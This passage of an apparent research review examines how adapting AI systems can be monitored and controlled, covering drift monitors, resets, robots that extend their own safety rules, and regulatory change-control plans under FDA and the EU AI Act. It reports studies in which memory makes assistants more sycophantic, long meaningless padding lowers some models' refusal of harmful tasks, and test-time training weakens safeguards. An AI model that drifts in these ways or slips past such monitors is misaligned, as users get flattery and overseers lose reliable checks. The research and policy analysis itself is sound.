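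Zhou and colleagues tried the method on clinical notes that an AI system drafted at a hospital in the 60 days before and after a known update. Monitors that learned what to look for detected the change much faster than those with a fixed measure. The questions showed that after the update clinicians less often had to restructure the notes or cut redundant material. The change was mostly an improvement, so a shift in the data isn't necessarily harmful. The researchers also warn that the pattern the monitor finds may only accompany the real cause, so an expert still has to interpret it. An operator could run the same method on a system's errors alone, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

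### How quickly a monitor can raise an alarm

*Test-time adaptation* means updating a model during use, usually from unlabeled inputs. It often changes more of the model than confined adaptation allows, but a monitor that tracks errors can work with either.

In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor that compares the adapting model's average error since release with the original model's error before release. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the adapting model's error exceeds an upper bound on the original model's error by more than a set tolerance, usually 5 percentage points. They cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 20 per cent, however long the monitor runs.

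The monitor has no labels after release, so it uses the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model is highly uncertain on 40 per cent of new inputs, and before release it was highly uncertain but correct on 6 per cent. If that 6 per cent share has not grown, at least 34 per cent of the new answers are wrong. The method relies on a slightly weaker assumption, because confident errors can offset some growth in that share. The monitor also resets the threshold for "highly uncertain" after each update, using 1,000 labelled examples from before release. With a fixed menu of settings, an operator could work out these thresholds in advance.

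On heavily corrupted photographs, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than 25 batches of images for every adaptation method tested. It raised no alarm on ordinary photographs, or on satellite images where the error rose but remained within the limit. It also detected a collapsed model that gave every image the same label. But it failed under severe shifts when adaptation changed only the model's last layer, because the uncertainty scores became too similar to separate right answers from wrong ones. Measuring each input's distance from the nearest class worked better in that case. Reweighting prediction heads also acts at the output, so an operator should check whether uncertainty is still informative before relying on it. Confirming the main assumption requires labels from the new conditions.

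A few labels make that assumption unnecessary. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. A second model guesses the missing labels, and the true labels correct its bias. If the guesses suggest an error rate of 20 per cent but understate the error by 5 points on the labelled cases, the estimate becomes 25 per cent. They tested this on fixed models whose inputs became harder:

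| Task | Step at which error passed the limit | Alarm, labels and guesses | Alarm, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 600 | about 760 | about 800 |
| Language model answering questions | 280 | about 500 | about 530 |

On the language task, the false alarm rate stayed below the 15 per cent target. The guesses saved a modest 30 or 40 steps. The label-free monitor raised no alarm during the image test, but Schirmer and colleagues designed it for models that adapt and report that its assumption can fail on static models.

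Even the faster alarms needed about 160 and 220 labelled cases after the error passed the limit. A hospital or a large group of users could supply that many, but not one person who labels ten pairs of answers. A long period of low error also slows these monitors, because they track the average error since they started. If a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time for 10,000 steps and then 30 per cent of the time, the average takes another 3,333 steps to pass 15 per cent, even with perfect measurement. An operator could start a new average whenever the setting changes, but would then have to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the restarts.

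A system could also detect failures without labels, by monitoring disagreement between models. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method raises few false alarms when the data change harmlessly, including on a large hospital dataset. Disagreement among approved heads would be easy to monitor too, but this would miss a need that all the heads fail to meet in the same way, which is a typical coverage failure.

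The statistical guarantees can also fail when a system monitors itself. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied forecasting models that learn from their recent errors while a monitor tracks the same errors. The monitor's nominal chance of a false alarm was 5 per cent, but it raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real data that the researchers had not corrupted. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, and consecutive forecasts shared 95 of them, so one bad stretch counted many times. Real data may contain genuine changes, so their simulation is clearer evidence. In it, the overlap alone increased the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 in 60 to 58 or 59.

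Adaptation also hid lasting changes from the monitor. The adapted model adjusted to a change within one forecast period, and its errors then looked normal, while the frozen model's errors stayed high. An operator of a confined system should therefore keep running the unadapted base model on a sample of cases and monitor its errors too, which also checks whether adaptation helps. Han and colleagues' adapted models did worse than the frozen ones in 29 of 30 comparisons when feedback arrived as late as it would in practice.

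### Returning to the base model

Confined adaptation is easy to undo after an alarm because the operator only has to restore the original coefficients. *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes an automatic reset for two models that adapt side by side. Each model has its own reliability signal, which requires no labels. When a fast average of that signal drops far enough below a slow one, the system restores that model's original weights without resetting the other.

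Resets on a fixed schedule work less well. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that these resets come too early or too late, and that accuracy drops sharply after each one because the model loses what it has learned. The paper proposes resetting only when collapse looks likely and starting with the layers nearest the output.

Returning to the base model isn't always safe, either. In *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), every method that used resets did worse on one hard image benchmark than a method without them, and the paper warns that a reset can do harm if the original model handles the new data very poorly. Some of the responses Han and colleagues tested also made forecasts worse or triggered too often on clean data. An approval should therefore cover the response to an alarm, and the developer should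 test that response under the conditions that trigger it.

In a coverage failure, a return to the base model at best prevents further damage. The user still doesn't get the behaviour they need.

### Asking a person

A robot that can't explain a demonstration can stop and ask, which Bobu and colleagues suggest for shared tasks. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, make the request more specific. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry coffee and always keeps the cup upright, but passes the laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β and compare the feature's variation in the person's demonstrations with its variation in simulated ones, where the demonstrator either did or didn't attend to it. The robot then names the feature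 it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind.

In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these requests recovered people's preferences better than random requests or further unguided demonstrations. However, the method only asks about features the robot already has. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which asks people to compare paths that differ in the uncertain features, has the same limit. Both can find the right weight for a known feature that received too little attention. If β is low for every weighting, the robot needs to ask a more open question, such as "What else matters in this task?", and someone has to turn the answer into a new feature.

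### Adding a component

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, describe a robot that extends its own list of safety rules. The rules are short texts about hazards such as sharp objects near a person. For each task, one model selects the rules that apply, and a planner writes a sequence of actions. A third model, the inspector, either approves the plan or rejects it and corrects the list of rules so the planner can try again. After three rejections, the robot calls for human help. In one test, the robot had to put a roll of tape on a shelf, and an added safety rule made it move a pair of scissors out of the way first.

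If the corrected list contains a rule that the store lacks, a reviewing model checks the correction, and the system adds the rule for future tasks:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ ΔCₜ,

where Cₜ is the current store and ΔCₜ the new rules. The set of components is therefore not fixed after release. The reviewer is GPT-5.5, the same model that writes the plans, so it may share the planner's blind spots. A person sees a new rule before the robot uses it only if someone adds that step.

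Besides changing the rules, the system retrains the model that selects them and trains the inspector further with a LoRA adapter. Even if the list of rules were frozen, an auditor would therefore be looking at a different system after each update. The basic actions, such as grasping an object and putting it down, stay the same. They limit what the robot can do, but they are general enough to allow many unsafe plans.

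The tests also show that storing a rule doesn't ensure its use. With 93 rules and 150 new combinations of task and scene, the selector found 37 per cent of the applicable rules, compared with 24 per cent for a search by similarity of meaning. The selector chose exactly the right set in 4 of the 150. The inspectors were much better at their own task. Depending on the underlying model, they judged 90 to 98 per cent of plans correctly and supplied about 98 per cent of the missing rules, but the whole correction was exactly right in only 35 to 67 per cent of the failures they caught.

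Wu and colleagues then ran the full system on five successive groups of ten scenes, updating it after each group. Of the plans that passed inspection, people judged 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5 in the respective groups to be safe and complete. Wu and colleagues attribute the uneven results to differences in difficulty between scenes. Groups of ten are too small to establish that the updates helped, and the system did worse on the middle groups than it had before any updates.

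An operator could keep the benefits of this design while holding the set of rules fixed between approvals. The inspector would propose new rules but not activate them, and the robot would ask for help in the meantime. Reviewers would test the proposed rules together with the old ones, and then a numbered release would replace the whole set. Users would wait longer for the behaviour they need, but an auditor could tell which set was running at any time.

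For adapters, the extra testing may be manageable, since adding a sixth adapter to the earlier menu of five would widen the menu's error margin only from 2.7 to 2.9 percentage points. The tests must use fresh cases, though, because the developer will probably have built the new adapter from the cases that revealed the failure, and good results on those are weak evidence of how it will do on others.

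## Learning from context and memory while the components stay fixed

A language-model assistant can adapt without changes to its weights or coefficients, because its answers also depend on the text it receives. That text, called the *context*, may include a system prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, documents, worked examples and notes from past sessions. Freezing the base model and restricting the coefficients control how the system turns text into answers, but not which text it receives.

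The restriction is still useful because it guarantees that the model gives every possible answer the same probability as before when the text and setting are the same. A conversation with an empty context also starts from exactly the system that testers examined. But the restriction gives no assurance about a conversation that opens with fifty pages of notes, unless the testers also tried conversations like that.

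### Context as a change to the weights

*In-context learning* is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. If a prompt contains several reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, a capable model will often swap the labels on the next review too.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that context has the same effect as a small change to the weights. A transformer block first passes each token through an attention layer, which gathers information from other tokens, and then through a small network. Let a be the attention layer's output for one token without the context, a_C its output with the context, and W the first weight matrix of the small network. Removing the context and adding

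ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / |a|²

to W leaves the block's output unchanged. To check this, multiply ΔW by a. Since aᵀa = |a|², the result is W(a_C − a), so (W + ΔW)a = Wa_C, which is what the network would have computed with the context. The change has rank one, like the smallest LoRA adapters.

The formula requires a to be nonzero, and this simple version leaves out skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it. With skip connections, the equivalent change also includes an added vector, much like a steering vector. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token position and block, with more realistic skip connections and normalisation. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covers the designs of current open models. The researchers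 removed the prompt from Gemma 3 models with one and four billion weights, changed the weights to compensate, and reproduced the original next-token probabilities almost exactly.

The change had to be recomputed for every token because a single fixed change is generally not enough. Suppose W leaves its input unchanged, and the context shifts the attention output (1, 0) by (0, 2) and the output (0, 1) by (3, 0). One fixed matrix can produce both shifts, but it must then shift (1, 1) by their sum, (3, 2). If the context shifts (1, 1) by (1, 0) instead, no fixed matrix can produce all three shifts.

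These changes are not confined to the span of the approved components. They depend on the base model and whatever text a user supplies, but the span is fixed by adapters that a developer trained earlier. Five adapters span at most five of the million dimensions in the space of 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, so the change that matches a given context will almost always lie outside the span.

This doesn't show that context is dangerous, because the equation holds for any text, including text that barely affects the answer, and even for an untrained network with random weights. A change outside the span may also have little effect on behaviour, as the experiments with projected adapters showed. Experiments are needed to measure how far context can change a model's behaviour.

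### How far text can shift behaviour

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison between prompts and adapters in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained LoRA adapters on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, written as if by someone who held a particular belief about themselves, such as that they were incapable. They then gave the models a questionnaire with six replies to each situation, each reflecting a different belief. Across ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, the adapters raised the share of replies that matched the trained belief by 14 to 24 percentage points on kinds of question that the training had not covered.

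Prompts did nearly as well as the adapters. The researchers tried a one-sentence statement of the belief, a description of a person who held it, and that description with 8 to 32 of the training examples. The best prompt for each model raised the share by 7 to 21 points. Prompts also reproduced the adapters' effects on other tasks in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. For example, models given the belief that they were incapable answered "I don't know" to factual questions more often.

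The description named some of the patterns that the questionnaire measured, so part of the prompts' effect may be word matching. When Wu and colleagues controlled for similarity of meaning between the text and the replies, the description's specific effect disappeared, but the adapters' effect remained. Even so, an operator who refused to approve the "incapable" adapter could not assume that the model would never behave as if that adapter were installed.

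Context can also combine with an approved steering vector. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers from a persona it rarely adopts, such as a narcissist. As the number of examples grew, the probability of answering in character rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. Steering changed how many examples were needed to reach the steep rise. A formula that adds the two effects in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, predicted the model's probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98.

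Adding to a behaviour's log-odds can change its probability suddenly. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 1 per cent, and the examples and the vector each add 3 to its log-odds. Either one alone raises the probability to 17 per cent, but together they raise it to 80 per cent. Someone who tested the vector only with short prompts would miss the combined effect. Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviours that they expected 128 examples to bring close to 100 per cent, so their results show what can happen but not how often.

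Ordinary reading has smaller effects. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to choose between opposing positions on 51 political questions, and gave them tasks in which each available action implied a position. The models then read up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures, or researched the subject themselves, and faced the same choices again. The table gives the rate at which their positions shifted:

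| Model | Stated views, after reading (%) | Stated views, after research (%) | Actions, after reading (%) | Actions, after research (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

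GPT-5's stated views hardly changed after research, so chance variation between one round of questions and the next probably explains little of their shift after reading. The figures for actions are less clear, because they are similar after reading and research and may include more chance variation. GPT-5's stated views shifted much more, by 54.7 per cent, after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions.

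The length of a prompt can change how often a model refuses harmful tasks, even if the added text is meaningless. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to 40 per cent. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 per cent to about 40 per cent according to the paper's results section, or to about 10 per cent according to its abstract. By then Grok's score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero, so refusing less did not make it more capable of harm. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate throughout. A refusal rate measured on short prompts is therefore poor evidence of the rate on long ones, which can be higher or lower.

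### Memory between conversations

Without memory, these effects end with the conversation. As *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes, a memory system carries them forward by extracting short notes from a conversation, retrieving those that seem relevant to a later one, and inserting them into the context. Some assistants skip the retrieval and put the whole list of notes in the system prompt. Either way, the assistant adapts to its user while every weight and coefficient stays the same.

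Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations to test whether a user's history makes models more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without a student's history, and measured how often the answer avoided saying that the user had done anything wrong. Adding a short memory profile of the student increased such agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini, more than adding the full conversations did. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full conversations but not with the profile, and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either.

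Memory can also affect what an assistant does. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models notes about a user's private life and then an unrelated professional task. In one scenario, a note that the user skims novels led the model to choose "quick" over "comprehensive" checks before merging a large product catalogue. Across eight models, such notes shifted 38 to 83 per cent of the critical options towards a worse value, while neutral notes did so for 5 to 12 per cent.

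These rates describe a worst case, because the researchers refined each of the 105 scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. When they swapped in notes written for other scenarios, 85 per cent of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 per cent for GPT-5.4. Memory software can make the problem worse by dropping a note's context, so that a remark about novels becomes a general preference for speed.

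Dabas and colleagues also examined the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. The notes moved them in the same direction as explicit instructions to behave that way. The notes therefore worked like unapproved steering vectors, but a log of coefficients would show no change.

### Training during use

*Test-time training* removes the restriction on weights. Before answering, the system makes a few training updates on the question or on related examples, answers with the changed weights, and then discards the changes. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) cites gains in learning from a few examples, using retrieved documents, and complex reasoning such as planning, but also finds that the method can weaken a model's safeguards.

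Test-time training can give each question its own version of the model, which no tester has seen. An auditor could rebuild that version only with the base model, the training examples, the exact training procedure and any random seeds. HyRe also adapts at test time, but it can set only the coefficients for heads that testers have already examined.

Reading examples in context can affect a model much as training on them does. Dherin and colleagues gave a small transformer examples of a linear function, either in its context or as training data. The weight changes that would have the same effect as the context closely resembled those from training, and both reduced the error in similar ways. A rule that freezes the weights forbids training but still permits this similar kind of learning from context.

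They also approximated a whole context with one fixed weight change, fitted to up to 100 sample questions. This worked well on new questions, though only in a one-block model of linear functions. If the method worked for language models, a developer could turn a useful prompt into a component and submit it for approval.

### Controlling the text

The case for confined adaptation is stronger if the operator also controls the context. Text is easier to inspect than weights. An operator can log the exact text behind each answer, and an auditor with the same model can remove one note at a time and rerun the model. With ten notes, that takes eleven runs, including one with all the notes present, or a few times as many if the answers vary by chance. The log will contain private information, so the operator also has to limit who can read it and how long to keep it.

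Information can be deleted more reliably from memory than from trained weights. Once a note and everything derived from it are gone, the note can no longer affect an answer. The operator has to find the derived text, though, because memory software may merge several notes into one.

Length caps and filters help less. A cap would avoid the collapse that Hadeliya and colleagues saw in Grok beyond 50,000 tokens, but a short profile was enough to make three of the models Jain and colleagues tested more agreeable. In Dabas and colleagues' tests, a small share of biased notes could cause nearly the full drift, and neither relevance filters nor protective instructions solved the problem. Instructions also tend to lose influence as a conversation grows (*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, 2026).

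The error bound for a finite menu depends heavily on the form of the memory. For the earlier menu of five adapters, 10,000 tests bounded the gap between observed and true failure rates at 2.7 percentage points. If the assistant also stores up to 1,000 tokens of free text, and each token takes four bits under a prior that favours ordinary language, the bound for the text alone is about 37 points. If the memory instead consists of twenty yes-or-no preferences, it has about a million possible states, and the bound for every combination of memory and adapter setting is only 3.8 points. The operator would still have to measure the failure rate for each combination in use, and the bound would cover only the kinds of task in the test.

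### Where the restriction covers most of the adaptation

In a classifier that receives one image at a time, such as the tumour detector in HyRe's tests, only the coefficients change between cases. Each image arrives without instructions, examples or notes, so approving the coefficients covers all the adaptation. The images can still change, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner, and the operator has to monitor for that separately.

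Reward models and safety judges are close to this case if they assess each item independently in a fixed format. The text they assess is written by someone else and may contain material meant to influence the verdict, but that influence does not carry over to later items.

The restriction only partly covers a chat assistant without memory. It controls what changes from one conversation to the next, but the assistant's behavior can still change within a conversation in response to the context. Testers can reduce this gap by capping conversation length and testing conversations up to that cap.

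An assistant with free-form memory, or an agent that reads documents and chooses actions over many hours, probably adapts mostly through the text in its context and memory. Approving its adapters is still worthwhile because it rules out one source of change and makes the rest easier to trace, but the approval would have to cover the memory as well. The "adaptation protocol" in *Where Should Learning Live?* does this by listing permitted pairs of text and parameter changes. A developer who wants firm limits could replace free-form notes with a fixed set of fields, but the assistant would then have no place to record a need that the fields leave out, which is the same kind of coverage failure as a missing head or adapter.

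## Rules that approve changes before they are made

Two legal schemes let a developer obtain approval for changes to an AI system before making them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. In the European Union, the AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Under both schemes, the developer must explain how the changed system will remain safe, not just list approved components.

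### The American statute and guidance

The maker of a medical device normally has to apply to FDA again for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, printed in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. The maker needs no new application for a change consistent with a plan FDA has already authorised. FDA may require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended.

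The statute also requires a device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker presumably can't win authorisation for an inadequate device by promising to improve it later. Some new devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. The statute requires their makers to compare them with the version of the predicate that FDA reviewed, not with versions changed later under a plan. Without this rule, a series of small changes could gradually lower the standard for new devices.

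FDA's detailed recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the current version, under the same title, was issued in August 2025. The FDA Group (2025) reports in the industry newsletter *RA/QA News Roll* that the revision removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The 2024 text had cited that administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and used its executive order's definition of AI. A plan has the same three parts in both versions. The revision also explains when a change still requires a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

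The guidance isn't binding, and a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law. But once FDA has authorised a plan, the maker has to follow it. FDA warns that departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court order.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the *description of modifications*, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should achieve. FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting data from new equipment, and improving performance for a particular group of patients within the approved population. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

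The second part, the *modification protocol*, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The maker must set the pass mark in advance. Test cases must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites.

FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. Suppose each update is allowed to lower sensitivity (the share of true cases the device detects) by up to 2 percentage points. If the maker compared each update only with the previous version, five updates could lower sensitivity by a total of 10 points. Comparing each update with the original as well limits the total loss to 2 points.

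If a new version fails the test, the maker must record the failure and must not release the change. The maker may repeat the test if the cause is unrelated to the plan.

The third part, the *impact assessment*, covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. This addresses the main weakness of approving components separately. FDA expects evidence that combining the changes is unlikely to introduce risks the maker hasn't dealt with, but it doesn't ask for a test of every combination. It adds that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes.

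### What still needs a new submission

FDA illustrates the boundary with invented devices:

| Device | Change allowed by the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin | Predicting a patient's deterioration before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Use on more phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
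| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for one group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding tube checker | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

In the monitor example, the maker retrained the model as planned and found that it could now also predict deterioration. The maker needs a new submission to advertise that ability because the plan contained no method for testing it. In the ventilator example, the authorisation no longer applied even though the change was in the plan, because the maker couldn't use the agreed reference standard (the method for deciding which answers are correct).

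### Automatic and local changes

A plan must state whether people or software will make each change. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes but treats them as more complex. It suggests that makers set clear limits on the range of automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before applying. It gives no general standard for how narrow the limits should be.

Changes may also differ between hospitals or patients, in which case the plan must explain which local conditions justify them and how often they will occur. The ventilator adviser is the example closest to reweighting at individual hospitals. Its maker retrains the model for patients with a particular condition, checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes, and installs the update only at the relevant sites.

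Users should learn from the labelling that the device has a plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. FDA recommends that, after a change, the labelling describe what changed, the data behind it and how well the device now performs. It should also cover any changes specific to the user's site. Public summaries should describe the planned changes and the tests, but makers can leave out trade secrets.

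### An update to a lung-disease test

Fibresolve is a device that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, without invasive procedures. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the device's maker updated it without a new submission, under a plan of this kind that FDA had authorised with the original device.

The plan uses older names for its parts. The "pre-specifications" define the types of change allowed, and the "algorithm change protocol" sets out how to develop and test them. The update involved retraining the model. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original (specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears). No patient could appear in both the training and the test data. The maker also had to show that the new version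 was *non-inferior* to the previous one in subgroups of patients, meaning worse by no more than a set margin.

The fixed overall targets prevent a gradual decline in average performance. The subgroup comparison gives weaker protection if "previous" always means the latest version, because small losses for one group could add up over several updates. Also comparing each subgroup's results with the original device's results for that subgroup would prevent this. Under FDA's current recommendations, a hospital using Fibresolve should be able to read in the labelling what the update changed, which data supported it and how the new version performs.

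This update changed far more than confined adaptation would allow. Retraining can alter any of the model's weights, so approval depended almost entirely on the limits set in advance and the tests the new version had to pass.

### How common plans are

Most AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024 did not have a predetermined change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices, or 16.7 per cent. Fifteen of the 28 were for radiology, four for neurology and three for anaesthesiology. Some makers may not expect to make any change that would require a plan, so the low share doesn't prove that makers find plans too difficult.

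The total number of AI devices has grown quickly since then. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports more than 1,247 by mid-2025, and Mesko (2026) reports more than 1,600 by September 2026 in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. If one in six of the roughly 350 additional devices had a plan, as in 2024, about 60 more devices would have one. This estimate is rough because the final guidance may have encouraged more makers to use plans.

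FDA intends to extend its guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) beyond AI to medical devices in general. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the final version among FDA's priorities, but FDA's *FY 2026 Real Time Report* for October to December 2025 does not include it. Regulators in other countries may also adopt such plans, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for doing so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

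### The European rule

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a *conformity assessment* before a high-risk system goes on sale, to check that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

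Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

The reference to performance matters for approved components because a provider who wrote only that "the coefficients may change" would describe a change to the system but not its effect on performance. A stronger description would give the permitted range of coefficients, the lowest acceptable accuracy, and the check that prevents a setting below that accuracy from running.

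The Act has no counterpart to FDA's detailed protocol. It doesn't specify, for example, whether the provider should compare a changed system with the original or with the latest version. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle such questions.

As adopted, the Act was to apply from 2 August 2027 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025, it also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where most of the high-risk requirements, including Article 43(4), would not apply to them directly. A medical device maker therefore has to check which version of the Act is in force before relying on Article 43(4).

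### A diagnostic model reweighted at each hospital

Suppose a maker sells a model that detects tumours in tissue images. Hospitals prepare and scan tissue differently, so the model has three heads, and each hospital uses its own labelled slides to set the heads' coefficients, which are nonnegative and sum to one. Lee and colleagues suggested HyRe for frozen medical models like this one, where changing the weights would require recertification.

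The American rules probably still apply when the weights stay frozen. They cover any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and new coefficients could turn a positive result into a negative one. The FDA also asks makers which parts of a model they plan to modify, and its examples include "only a certain set of coefficients". A cautious maker would therefore include reweighting in its plan.

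The description of modifications would state the permitted range of each coefficient, the formula and temperature that set them, and the starting value of 1/3 for each head. It would also state what prompts a change, such as a new scanner, and whether software or a person applies it. The protocol would specify how many slides a hospital must label, who decides the correct answers, how to keep the slides used to set the coefficients separate from those used for testing, and the minimum sensitivity and specificity required to pass. If a hospital's new coefficients failed, it would keep the equal ones, which the maker must already have shown to be safe and effective.

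### Would approving the heads be enough?

Approving each head separately would not be enough, even though every permitted setting is a weighted average. Suppose the model reports a tumour when the average score is at least 0.5. In a test on 30 slides with tumours, all three heads score 27 of them above 0.5. On each of the other three slides, a different head gives 0 and the remaining two give 0.6:

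| Coefficients | First difficult slide | Second difficult slide | Third difficult slide | Tumours missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head only | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Second head only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Third head only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 |

Each of the three heads misses one tumour in 30, but their equal-weight average misses three. An approver who accepted any head that missed no more than one would have approved all three heads and still allowed a setting that misses three times as many tumours.

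A slightly different test covers every setting at once. As with the reward model, no permitted setting can reverse a result on which all the heads agree, so a setting can miss a tumour only if at least one head misses it. The maker can count the slides on which at least one head misses a tumour, here 3 of 30, and no permitted setting will miss more than that. The maker needs only one statistical certificate for this worst-case rate, however many settings the plan permits. The same method gives an upper limit on false alarms.

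The worst-case rate may be unacceptably high, and it applies only to slides like those in the test. A new hospital's scanner could produce images that two of the heads misread. So the maker still needs evidence from each hospital, or from enough hospitals to show that the procedure usually works.

Both kinds of evidence are hard to collect. If the reweighted model finds all 50 tumours in a local test, its true miss rate could still be almost 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the maker tests the whole procedure at 20 randomly chosen hospitals and it passes at every one, it could still fail at up to 14 per cent of similar hospitals, at the same confidence level. A sensible plan would combine a large study of the procedure before release with a smaller check at each site.

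### What the texts leave open

FDA doesn't set a general size for the local test, which is settled separately for each plan. A device that carries a unique identifier also needs a new identifier for each new version or model, but the guidance doesn't specify whether a model with different coefficients at each of 300 hospitals counts as 300 versions. A maker could give the model one identifier and record each hospital's coefficients in the labelling for that hospital, but FDA would have to agree.

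In Europe, it is unclear whether reweighting counts as learning under the AI Act. The Act's recitals describe learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. Software recalculating the coefficients each month fits that description better than an engineer setting them once during installation. The distinction may not matter much, because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment.

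It is also unclear how precisely the provider must determine the changes. A list of permitted settings would clearly be precise enough, while a promise to "improve performance" would be too vague. A fixed formula with a range of coefficients and a pass mark lies between the two, and the case for accepting it seems strong because an assessor can test the formula and the limits in advance.

A hospital that sets coefficients outside the documented range could become legally responsible for the system, because Article 25 of the AI Act gives a provider's duties to a hospital that makes a substantial modification. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events that help identify such modifications, and storing the coefficients with each result would be a simple way to do this. European medical device law has its own rules on changes, which still apply despite the exception in the AI Act.

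### A change with a test, or a list of parts

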